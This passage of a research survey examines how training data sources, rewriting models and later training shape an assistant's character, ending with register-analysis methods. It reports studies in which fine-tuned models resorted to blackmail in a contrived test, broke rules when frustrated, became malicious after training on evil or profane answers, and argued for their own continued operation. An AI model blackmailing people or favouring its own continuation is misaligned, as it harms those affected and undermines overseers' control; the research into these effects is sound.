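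| Training stories | Chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support | Chose a logic task over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to prefer spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to prefer emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The preference partly spread to puzzles and comforting films or books, which the stories never mentioned. Copying phrases can't easily explain this, because no character said they preferred one task to another. The experiment also suggests that even when the advice in a training example is accurate and helpful, an attitude in the surrounding description can affect the model.

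### Which characters have the most influence?

The researchers then put two kinds of helper, one helpful and one dismissive, in the same dataset and gave each a different quirk. When someone told them not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers repeated the training with the quirks swapped, in case the bee quirk was easier to learn.

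A smaller gap appeared between polite characters who gave help (about 30%) and polite characters who asked for it (about 20%). The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the assistant learns more from characters who resemble it. When they instructed the same models to be dismissive, the models switched to the dismissive characters' quirk, so training had taught them both quirks and linked each to a type of character.

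Resemblance can involve unexpected features. In another set of stories, some helpers owned objects with the name of an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, while others owned objects from less prestigious ones. The researchers added the names only after the stories were complete, so nothing else differed systematically. The assistant adopted the elite characters' quirk 49.6% of the time and the other characters' quirk 21.7% of the time.

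Moral views also transferred. When elite characters in the training data argued for protecting future generations and the others argued for helping people alive today, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its written answers. The figure was 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities to characters at random, and 21.1% when the elite characters argued for helping people alive today. The effect was less clear in a test with charities, where the model chose the future-focused charity 71.8% of the time when elite characters had argued for future generations and 69.2% of the time when universities had been assigned at random.

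The researchers suggest that the assistant's internal representation resembles that of a graduate of an elite university, perhaps because both have technical expertise. They doubt the alternative explanation that models give more weight to prestigious sources, because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether models adopted its factual claims.

### Why the stories may conflict with persona selection

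Under the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about what the Assistant is like. But these stories are about other people, and the Assistant only writes them on request, so the characters' behaviour gives no direct evidence about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* also notes that arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees, are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining.

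The researchers suggest a different mechanism. When a helper in a story responds to an insult with sabotage, training links sabotage to the internal state the network is in just before that response. An insult in a real conversation puts the network in a similar state, so it reacts the same way. The two states are more similar if the character behaved like the assistant earlier in the story. In early experiments, making the characters AIs instead of humans didn't noticeably increase the effect, so whether a character is an AI seems to matter less than whether it is helpful.

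The conflict may be fairly small. A model could learn from the stories that helpful people become treacherous when insulted, then infer that the Assistant would too because it is a helpful character. Marks and colleagues already allow for some indirect learning about the Assistant, since their theory covers models that change after reading plain statements about how an assistant behaves.

Both accounts predict that resemblance matters, but the size of the effect in real training is uncertain. Some simple quirks survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But in a base model, the transfer was much weaker when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining data.

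### Would an advice columnist have more influence than an advertisement?

These results suggest that advice columns may influence an assistant more than advertisements do. A columnist answers people's problems with guidance, much as an assistant does, while an advertiser tries to sell to people who haven't asked for anything. The columnist is also closer to the therapists and consultants that appeared when researchers pushed base models towards the assistant. A columnist's habit of deciding who is at fault could therefore transfer more readily than an advertiser's habit of praising products. This is an inference from experiments on stories and roles, none of which compared the two genres.

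By similar reasoning, encyclopedia writers would be fairly close to the assistant, because they synthesise information calmly, and sarcastic forum users would be further away. But the university experiment suggests that intuition alone isn't a reliable way to judge resemblance.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some wider support in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattering users or constantly mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). The further a prompt moved the model from its default character, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. This correlation averaged 0.72 for one of the two base models and 0.59 for the other.

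Most instruction data trains the default assistant directly, so these results suggest that habits learned from it could spread widely. However, the study varied the model's instructions, not the source of the training text.

Conversion complicates the comparison because it presents every source's text as the assistant's own words. Suppose a rewriting model turns an advertisement into a polite, impartial-sounding answer that still recommends the product. The Bayesian example predicts that this will weaken the advertisement's influence, because the answer looks less like a salesperson's work. The affinity effect would tend to strengthen that influence, because the answer sounds more like the assistant, and the assistant learns most from characters who resemble it.

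Vetter and colleagues found that content about villains had a stronger effect after conversion, which offers a little evidence for the second prediction. If the same applies to sales pages, removing the sales language could make the remaining recommendation more influential.

### Is the cause register or content?

Most of these experiments changed the content of the training texts as well as how they were written. The insecure code contained security flaws, and the characters who sabotaged others gave bad advice. Even in the spreadsheet stories, where the dialogue was always helpful, the narration conveyed a preference. A sceptic could reasonably argue that models learn behaviours and attitudes from the content of their data, and that register has little to do with it. Xing and colleagues' study of junk posts is open to the same objection.

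In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that character matters more than incorrect content. They kept users' questions the same, generated answers from an "evil" character, and compared their effect with that of ordinary incorrect advice. The evil answers made models much more malicious. The incorrect advice had almost no such effect, but it did lower the models' scores on a knowledge test.

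But an evil character's answers contain malicious ideas, so this experiment compares two kinds of content. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also depends on a strict measure that counted only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Vetter and colleagues did find misalignment after training on subtly harmful advice.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes a small amateur experiment that separates register from content more cleanly. The pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist had Llama 3.1 8B write answers about Wikipedia topics, then used another model to add swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked the results for other changes, such as hostility to the reader, and about 2,000 answers passed.

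Besides learning to swear, Llama became gruff, selfish or crude when answering unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies. A few of its answers were clearly malicious, while a model trained on the polite versions gave no malicious answers. megasilverfist concluded that nearly everything Llama wrote was in character for someone who swears a lot. In a later post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist reported that the internal changes also differed from those in other misaligned models.

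This is some of the best evidence that register can affect character on its own, but it is weak. It comes from one small model and one person, who judged many of the answers by hand because the automatic grader marked down harmless swearing. The polite training set was also larger than the profane one. Swearing is an extreme change for an assistant that almost never swore, so a few hedges or exclamation marks might have a much smaller effect.

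A simpler explanation, which megasilverfist planned to test, is that once an answer contains a swear word, the most likely continuation is whatever people who swear tend to write next. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to begin with "Great news!" may go on to recommend a purchase because texts with that opening usually do. Imitating wording could therefore change a model's recommendation even if its character is otherwise the same.

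A method from another area could help distinguish the two. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied a model that expressed frustration and broke more rules when users kept rejecting its answers. Fine-tuning reduced both. To check that the model wasn't just responding to its own calmer earlier messages, they gave the original and fine-tuned versions identical conversation histories. The fine-tuned version still expressed less frustration and broke fewer rules. Researchers could similarly give a model trained on sales pages a neutral opening to an answer about battery life and see whether it still goes on to recommend a new phone.

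## How much comes from the source, and how much from the rewriting model or later training?

In many pipelines, a rewriting model writes the words that an assistant learns to produce, rather than the forum user or copywriter. This raises a serious objection to the idea that source genres shape an assistant. If one model rewrites forum threads, encyclopedia articles and sales pages, all the answers may come out in that model's style, and the assistant would take on the model's character whatever the documents were like. Preference optimisation may then change much of what remains of the sources' influence.

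### How closely do models resemble their teachers?

Fine-tuned models pick up their teachers' style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared part-of-speech sequences in answers from several teacher models and their students. Students reproduced their own teacher's most characteristic patterns more than those of other teachers, in both mathematics and conversation.

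Models also pick up the layout and length of their teachers' replies. In *PersonaFactory*, teacher models wrote one set of replies without any guidance on style and another after receiving a description of the user. A Llama model trained on the first set used headers in 71.5% of its answers, which had a median length of 497 words. With the second set, the figures were 12.9% and 195 words. The users' messages were identical in both sets, so the differences came from how the teachers wrote.

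Headers and sentence patterns are matters of style. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked at behaviour instead, in a June 2026 post on why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove a trait. The team studied three traits that Gemini models show after SFT:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The team gave it 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted the answers that expressed doubt.
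- **Blackmail.** The team counted how often the model resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.
- **Negative emotion.** The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and assembled four sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team generated the other three sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then fine-tuned the pretraining-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so the runs differed only in which models wrote the answers.

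Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. The results for Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern. Teachers that scored higher on these two traits generally produced students that did too, although students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT data with the Olmo prompts, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Pretraining probably also contributed, because Olmo's base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

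The objection is therefore partly right, since the teacher largely determined two of the three traits. But the student didn't inherit the teacher's character as a whole. The three traits behaved so differently that the team concluded one general "Gemini-ness" was unlikely to explain them.

The team calls these results preliminary. The blackmail results need particular care because a model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity, which probably explains why Olmo never did it. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers. But it also blackmailed least often in the cases where it did notice, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

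### Why replacing answers reveals more than deleting them

To find the examples that produced each trait, the team first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share of the data, while blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini examples and varied more between runs. The team regards the steady rise as mild support for explanations like the persona selection model, in which each answer adds a little evidence about the assistant's character.

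It then picked out prompts that seemed relevant to a trait. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for 540, one of the answers involved role-play. The table shows how changing the date prompts affected date confusion and how changing the role-play prompts affected blackmail. The pattern was the same for both.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Was the trait present? |
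|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | No |

Deleting the examples left the trait almost unchanged because Gemini's remaining answers could still produce it. Some of those answers may have contained milder versions of the behaviour, or the model may have generalised from Gemini's overall manner to how such an assistant would treat a date. With no examples about dates, the training data contained nothing to counter the trait.

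Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's gave the model a different example to learn from where the trait would appear. Deleting Gemini's answers without replacing them did almost nothing, so most of the effect must have come from adding Olmo's. In the first row of the table, Gemini's answers to a small set of prompts were enough to teach the trait to a model that otherwise learned from Olmo's.

Replacing answers is also a cleaner experiment than deleting examples, because it keeps the number and mix of prompts constant, so any change in behaviour must come from the answers. Researchers can replace half or all of a dataset, whereas deleting that much would leave the model with too little to learn from.

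Suppose a developer deletes every answer about phones that came from a sales page, and the assistant still tells people to buy a new phone. Sales pages may still have influenced it, because converted pages about laptops and loans could have taught the same habit. The developer would learn more by keeping the questions about phones and replacing the answers with ones from independent reviewers.

Small groups of examples can have effects that are hard to predict from their subject. The team added Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset to Olmo's responses, and blackmail increased, even though the added responses made up less than 1% of the data. Gemini or Olmo had refused each of these prompts. A developer could therefore be wrong to assume that sales pages are too rare in a dataset to matter, although blackmail was the noisier of the two measures.

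### What if the source supplies only the questions?

Some conversions take little from a document except a request. In Web as Response, for example, the rewriting model drafts its answer before it reads the document. The result for negative emotion suggests that the document's genre can still matter in such cases, through the prompts themselves.

The team isn't sure why the prompts had this effect. Gemini's own SFT prompts may provide too little information about how to respond to criticism, in which case the model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Or some of those prompts may lead to frustrated answers, which the model then learns to imitate.

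If the second explanation is correct, a source genre could influence an assistant by bringing out particular habits in the rewriting model. Role-play is a likely example. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that tendency can reach the training data only through prompts that invite role-play. Posts from r/AmItheAsshole might similarly lead a rewriting model to write more verdicts about blame than questions based on encyclopedia articles would. Two assistants trained on answers from the same rewriting model could therefore differ even if those answers contained no phrases from either source.

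This is an inference, because the Gemini and Olmo prompts differ in subject and difficulty as well as source. But it does mean we can't rule out a source effect just because the rewriting model wrote every answer.

### Can a trait pass through unrelated text?

A rewriting model might also pass on its character through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. Students trained on the remaining sequences chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The effect can go beyond a one-word answer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*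 (2026) gives the example of a student that replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Gisler and colleagues tested a setup much closer to document conversion. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. This copy chose dolphins 19.1 points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for three other animals were under 4 points, and one of those was not statistically significant.

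When a teacher model that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, the preference for dolphins in a student model trained on the paraphrases still rose by 18.1 points. If the same thing happened between any two models, a rewriting model could pass on its preferences through perfectly faithful rewrites of any source.

It appears to work mainly between copies of the same model, however, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity:

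v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's internal activity in nearly the same direction as the teacher's had shifted. When the researchers undid the student's shift along the direction it had learned, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, so the traces that one model leaves in a list of numbers have little effect on a different model trained on them.

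Google DeepMind's team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because date confusion and blackmail passed from one model to the other even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began training from different random weights. A simple version of subliminal learning would also predict that students inherit every trait, but the students' negative emotion didn't track the teacher's.

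Different starting weights make subliminal learning unlikely here, but they don't exclude it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between small models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, though it was far weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 points. When both weights and data order differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank training (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues observed it only with LoRA, while Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of a model's weights.

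The more likely explanation for the Gemini results is that the answers contained meaningful signs of each trait, such as doubts about a date or enthusiasm for role-play. A source document can also supply such signs, and they may survive rewriting by another model. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the trained models still picked up a favourable attitude from the original answers after a second model had paraphrased every answer.

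### How much of a source can a rewriting model replace?

A rewriting model can replace an encyclopedia's register quickly and almost completely. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a voice assistant that didn't sound like someone reading a Wikipedia article aloud. They converted Wikipedia sections in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a question and an answer based on the section.
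2. It rephrased the answer in a conversational tone while keeping the meaning.
3. A program calculated the answer's Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences. Gemini simplified any answer that scored under 75, and the researchers discarded it if it still failed after three attempts.

One answer about a closed swimming pool ends with a formal sentence about a historical marker "funded by the Franklin Rotary Club". The conversational version begins with "Well" and ends by mentioning a marker "that the Franklin Rotary Club paid for". It states the same facts but no longer sounds like an encyclopedia.

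The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model and two OpenAI models on up to 9,000 of these pairs. In most configurations, 100 training examples made over 90% of answers conversational (a score of at least 60), although instructions in the prompt had failed to do so before training.

This strongly supports the objection as far as wording is concerned, but a reading-ease score doesn't measure stance. An assistant could chat in short sentences and still decline to make a recommendation, as an encyclopedia would, and Marquardt and Brule didn't test for that.

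*PersonaFactory* tested two ways of giving the assistant's replies a new style, using 1,000 conversations from two synthetic datasets. A model either wrote a new reply in the requested style or restyled the existing one. Another model then judged separately whether the reply had that style and whether it matched the original's content.

| Version of the reply | Has the requested style | Same content as the original |
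|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| Regenerated with no style instruction | 25.7% | 42.4% |
| Regenerated in the requested style | 79.5% | 25.4% |
| Original restyled | 57.5% | 93.0% |

Regeneration produced the requested style much more often than restyling, but the restyling figure includes replies that were left unchanged. In 35% of turns, the restyled version had lost a protected passage, such as a quotation or a number, so the program kept the original reply. If those originals had the requested style as rarely as the originals did overall, then about 79% of the replies that were restyled had it, the same rate as for regeneration.

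A rewriting model that works from the existing text can change the voice and usually keep the content. A model that writes a new reply from scratch tends to produce different content, partly because most requests have several reasonable answers. In a related test, two replies that a model wrote independently to the same message had the same content only 59.6% of the time.

The original replies came from chatbots, and a model might change more when rewriting a hostile forum post. The judge also checked only whether the overall content was the same, so it could have missed small changes such as a dropped hedge or a softened criticism.

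The choice of rewriting model also matters. When *PersonaFactory* had four models rewrite users' messages under identical instructions, the share of messages that took on the requested style ranged from about 61% to 96%. The model with the highest share preserved the user's intent in only about 38% of messages, compared with about 77% for the two models that preserved it most often.

The choice of rewriting model can also affect values. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with answers by GPT-4.1 that showed concern for animal welfare or argued for the model's own continued operation. Either GPT-4.1 or the student model then rewrote the same answers to make the reasons more explicit. The student showed both traits more strongly after training on GPT-4.1's versions. If researchers comparing source genres used a different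 rewriting model for each genre, they could easily mistake an effect like this for a difference between genres.

### Does later training decide how much an assistant hedges?

Preference optimisation can reduce the hedging an assistant might learn from forum answers, which hedge a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023. Among the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models, the base versions used more hedges than boosters (words that strengthen a claim), while the versions trained on human preferences used more boosters.

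Zhou and colleagues traced this to the preference data. They tested a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences and guides later training. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged openings such as "I think it's".

In the datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly rarer in preferred texts (2.72% against 2.95%), so people seem to have disliked uncertainty rather than liked confidence. The gaps are small, and some of the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence because the researchers varied only the opening phrase.

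Those models are now old, but newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. The researchers' correction significantly reduced this bias in every model they tested. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models also favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time. Both biases would put a tentative, single-paragraph forum answer at a disadvantage.

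Preference training can also increase hedging, depending on who or what judges the responses. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a model that describes images, before and after DPO on pairs that a language model had rated. Hedging increased on all three benchmarks. On one of them, "seems to be" and its variants rose from 82 occurrences to 315.

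A rewriting model may also add its own hedges. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes "performed" hesitancy, which is mostly stylistic, from signs of genuine uncertainty. It found that performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in text by language models as in text by either of two groups of human writers. An assistant may have learned to say "perhaps" from a forum, the rewriting model or a judge, and counting the finished assistant's hedges won't show which.

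Yet some differences between kinds of training text, such as each language's norms for expressing certainty, can apparently survive later training. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those in Mandarin were boosters, which express certainty. The researchers note that the models generally matched each language's documented norms. They had shown the models a few examples first, which may have affected the figures.

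Further SFT can weaken values as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model whose fine-tuning had reduced its harmful behaviour in scenarios that tempt it to protect its own interests. When they trained it further on ordinary, unrelated requests, it had lost 88% of that improvement at its lowest point. A version also trained on documents about the intended values before fine-tuning lost only 39%. They ran each test once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Such losses aren't inevitable, since the stages after SFT changed little in Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only and production models.

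### Which conversions leave room for a source effect?

The objection is strongest when a model writes a new answer and weakest when the conversion keeps the document's own wording. The table lists a judgement for each type of conversion, leaving aside the effects of any later training.

| Conversion | What the source can still shape | What the rewriting model mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Light editing, or an unchanged document with a new instruction | Wording, stance and omissions | The instruction, if a model writes it |
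| Extraction with refinement, or rewriting from the document | Facts, opinions and omissions | Tone, hedging and layout |
| A new draft that the model corrects from the document | Choice of questions and some facts | Nearly everything in the answer |

*FineInstructions* belongs in the first row because it copies most of each answer from the document. Both the register and the opinions of the source reach the model, so if source genres affect assistants at all, the effect should be easiest to find in data like this.

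In the second row, the assistant will probably sound like the rewriting model, and a developer should look for source effects in its recommendations. A restyled sales page can still encourage buying, just as 93% of the restyled chatbot replies had the same content as the originals. The rewriting model might use its own knowledge to add drawbacks the page left out, but instructions to stay close to the source would make that less likely.

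In the last row, sales pages would affect the assistant mostly through the questions the rewriting model writes from them. Given a product page, the model may write "Which of the new phones has the best camera?" more often than "Is my three-year-old phone still good enough?" The assistant would then get plenty of practice helping people choose a phone but very little telling them to keep the one they have.

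## How can register analysis measure what has been carried over?

An answer converted from a forum post or sales page can keep traces of its source that few readers would notice, such as slightly more pronouns or fewer nouns than usual. Linguists have long counted such features to compare registers. Developers could use the same counts to estimate how much of the source's language survives conversion and how much reaches the trained model.

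### How multidimensional analysis works

Douglas Biber set out the standard method, multidimensional analysis, in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It groups grammatical features that tend to occur together. For example, people who use many contractions also tend to write "I", "you" and "think", and they use fewer nouns and long words. Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and reduced them to six of these groups, which he called dimensions.

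A statistical technique called factor analysis finds the groups. It treats the standardised frequency of each feature j in a text as a combination of a few underlying factors and a remainder e:

x_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + e_j

Here f_1 and f_2 are the text's positions on the factors. The loading λ shows how strongly a feature is associated with a factor, and a negative loading means that the feature becomes rarer as features with positive loadings become more common. Researchers have to work out what a factor means from the features and the texts.

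In pybiber, a free program that replicates Biber's method, the analysis has six steps:

1. Count each feature and convert the count to a rate per 1,000 words. (Average word length and variety of vocabulary have their own scales.)
2. Drop any feature whose strongest correlation with another feature is 0.2 or less.
3. Decide how many factors to keep by checking how much variation each one explains.
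4. Extract the factors and rotate them, which makes each feature load mainly on one factor where possible.
5. For each factor, keep only the features with loadings above 0.35 or below −0.35.
6. Score every text on every factor.

The program's documentation applies these steps to 170 student papers from 17 disciplines. Discipline explained 55% of the variation between papers on one factor, yet two biology papers scored −19.7 and +10.8 on it. Because single texts vary so much, an audit should compare averages over many texts.

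Most audits won't need a new factor analysis, because a program can score any English text on Biber's original dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | "I", "you", contractions and "think" raise the score; nouns and long words lower it |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past-tense verbs, "he" and "she" raise it |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Clauses with "which" or "whom" raise it; "here" and "yesterday" lower it |
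| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "Should", "will", infinitives and "if" raise it |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passive verbs and "therefore" raise it |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "That" clauses, as in "I said that he left", raise it |

"On-line" here means that the speaker is composing in real time and has nothing to do with the internet.

The names of the dimensions can mislead. In the mortgage example, the columnist's sentence contains "if", "to move" and "should", so it would score high on persuasion. The lender's "Lock in a lower rate today" has none of the typical features, although the lender is the one trying to sell something.

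Scores also depend on the program that does the counting, so an audit should use the same program for every text. Biber's program isn't publicly available, but *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* describes how another linguist, Andrea Nini, rebuilt it from Biber's published rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a tenant's 600-word forum post about a deposit contains 42 first-person pronouns. The rate is 42 / 600 × 1,000 = 70 per 1,000 words.

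Nouns are far more common than contractions, so adding the raw rates would let nouns dominate the result. Standardising puts all features on the same scale:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a reference corpus, a broad collection of texts. If first-person pronouns have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, the post's z is (70 − 30) / 20 = 2.0. A dimension's score is the sum of the z values for features with positive loadings minus the sum for those with negative loadings, as in the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores*.

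The table does this for four texts on the same deposit question. It uses only five features, while Biber's Dimension 1 has more than twenty. Every number is invented, including the reference values. Private verbs, such as "think" and "feel", describe mental states. The baseline is an answer the rewriting model wrote without seeing the forum post.

| Feature (sign of loading) | Reference mean (SD) | Forum post: rate (z) | Converted response: rate (z) | Trained model's answer: rate (z) | Baseline: rate (z) |
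|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns (+) | 30 (20) | 70 (2.0) | 10 (−1.0) | 6 (−1.2) | 4 (−1.3) |
| Contractions (+) | 15 (15) | 45 (2.0) | 18 (0.2) | 12 (−0.2) | 9 (−0.4) |
| Private verbs (+) | 20 (10) | 35 (1.5) | 21 (0.1) | 18 (−0.2) | 16 (−0.4) |
| Nouns (−) | 180 (40) | 140 (−1.0) | 204 (0.6) | 220 (1.0) | 236 (1.4) |
| Descriptive adjectives before nouns (−) | 60 (20) | 40 (−1.0) | 64 (0.2) | 74 (0.7) | 80 (1.0) |
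| **Dimension 1 score** | | **7.5** | **−1.5** | **−3.3** | **−4.5** |

The forum post's score, for example, is 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − (−1.0) − (−1.0) = 7.5.

### The carry-over ratio

We can now define carry-over on a dimension as the share of the distance between the baseline and the source that remains:

carry-over = (score − baseline) / (source − baseline)

For the converted response, this is (−1.5 + 4.5) / (7.5 + 4.5) = 3 / 12, or 25%. For the trained model's answer, it is 1.2 / 12, or 10%. Strictly, the trained model needs its own baseline, such as a copy trained on answers the rewriting model wrote without sources. The example assumes that this copy would also score −4.5.

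The baseline separates the source's influence from the rewriting model's habits, which can be strong. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that made only minimal edits to human writing still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. Rewriting also made the Apple press release more enthusiastic, but the version the model wrote without the source was enthusiastic too, so the added enthusiasm probably wasn't carried over.

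The ratio becomes unstable when the source and the baseline have similar scores. Suppose an encyclopedia article scores −5.0 and the baseline is still −4.5. A converted answer that scores −4.2 then has a carry-over of −60%, and one that scores −5.3 has 160%. The two answers are only 1.1 points apart, less than a tenth of the distance between the forum post and its baseline. Encyclopedias are especially likely to cause this problem because assistants already tend to write in a similar register.

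Several precautions help:

- Calculate one ratio from the average scores of a whole genre, because a few extreme ratios can distort an average of individual ones.
- Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the texts to get a confidence interval.
- Report the distances themselves alongside the percentage.
- Leave out the ratio if the gap between source and baseline is no larger than the gap between two random halves of the source texts.

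Checking individual features also helps, because both "I" and "you" raise the score on Dimension 1. An assistant that often addresses the user as "you" could therefore appear to have absorbed a forum's habit of telling personal stories.

### What has the method found in text by language models?

Assistants have a distinctive register, so any effect of a source genre has to be detectable against it. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages of about 500 words from speech, fiction, news and other genres. Each model continued the passages in the same style, and the researchers compared the results with the next 500 words of the originals.

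GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "The tenant wrote back, asking for a list", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalisations, such as "deduction" from "deduct", 2.1 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than Meta's instruction-tuned versions. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. This suggests that instruction tuning, rather than a lack of ability, produces much of the assistant style. But Meta and OpenAI haven't published their tuning details, so the researchers couldn't trace the style to particular data.

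Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, extended this approach to 16 models and two languages. They built a collection called AI-Brown by having models continue texts from a corpus of British English, and a similar one in Czech. For each dimension d, they divided a model's average shift by a measure of how much human texts vary from one half to the other:

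b_d = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between human halves

They then combined the values for the six English dimensions into one distance, B = √(b_1² + … + b_6²).

The comparison with human halves matters because people's writing changes as a text goes on. In the English corpus, the second halves scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, so they were more informational. A developer who compared the openings of forum posts with complete answers could mistake this drift for an effect of conversion.

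Most models shifted English texts towards informational production, explicit reference and non-abstract information. They reproduced narrative style fairly well and were weakest on Dimension 3. Milička and colleagues list the poles of that dimension in the opposite order from Biber, so the sign is worth checking when comparing scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, with a shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, where its Dimension 1 scores clustered around −30 regardless of the original.

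The researchers compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a text-completion version that had also had some preference training. The two differed mainly in fiction and barely in news and academic writing. Converting source texts into instruction data may likewise remove more of the original register from personal stories than from encyclopedia articles, a pattern that also appeared when models revised stories from Reddit.

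The shifts in Czech were much larger. The best Czech result was Claude 3 Opus's distance of nearly 40, about as bad as the worst English results. Distances in the two languages aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech analysis uses eight different dimensions and the standard error depends on the number of texts. Still, some models missed the human style on all eight Czech dimensions, while no model missed it on all six English ones. The Czech data provide little evidence about instruction tuning because the true base models could not produce usable Czech.

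The system prompt also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's long original prompt resembled newer OpenAI models more than it resembled itself with a short prompt. An audit of a trained model should therefore use the same system prompt throughout.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested whether a model changes register as much as people do. They took 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries and had ChatGPT-3.5 write essays and entries on the same topics. They then ran a new factor analysis on 20 common features. On the first dimension, which reflects a text's information density, the human essays differed clearly from the human Wikipedia entries, while ChatGPT's essays and entries both resembled Wikipedia.

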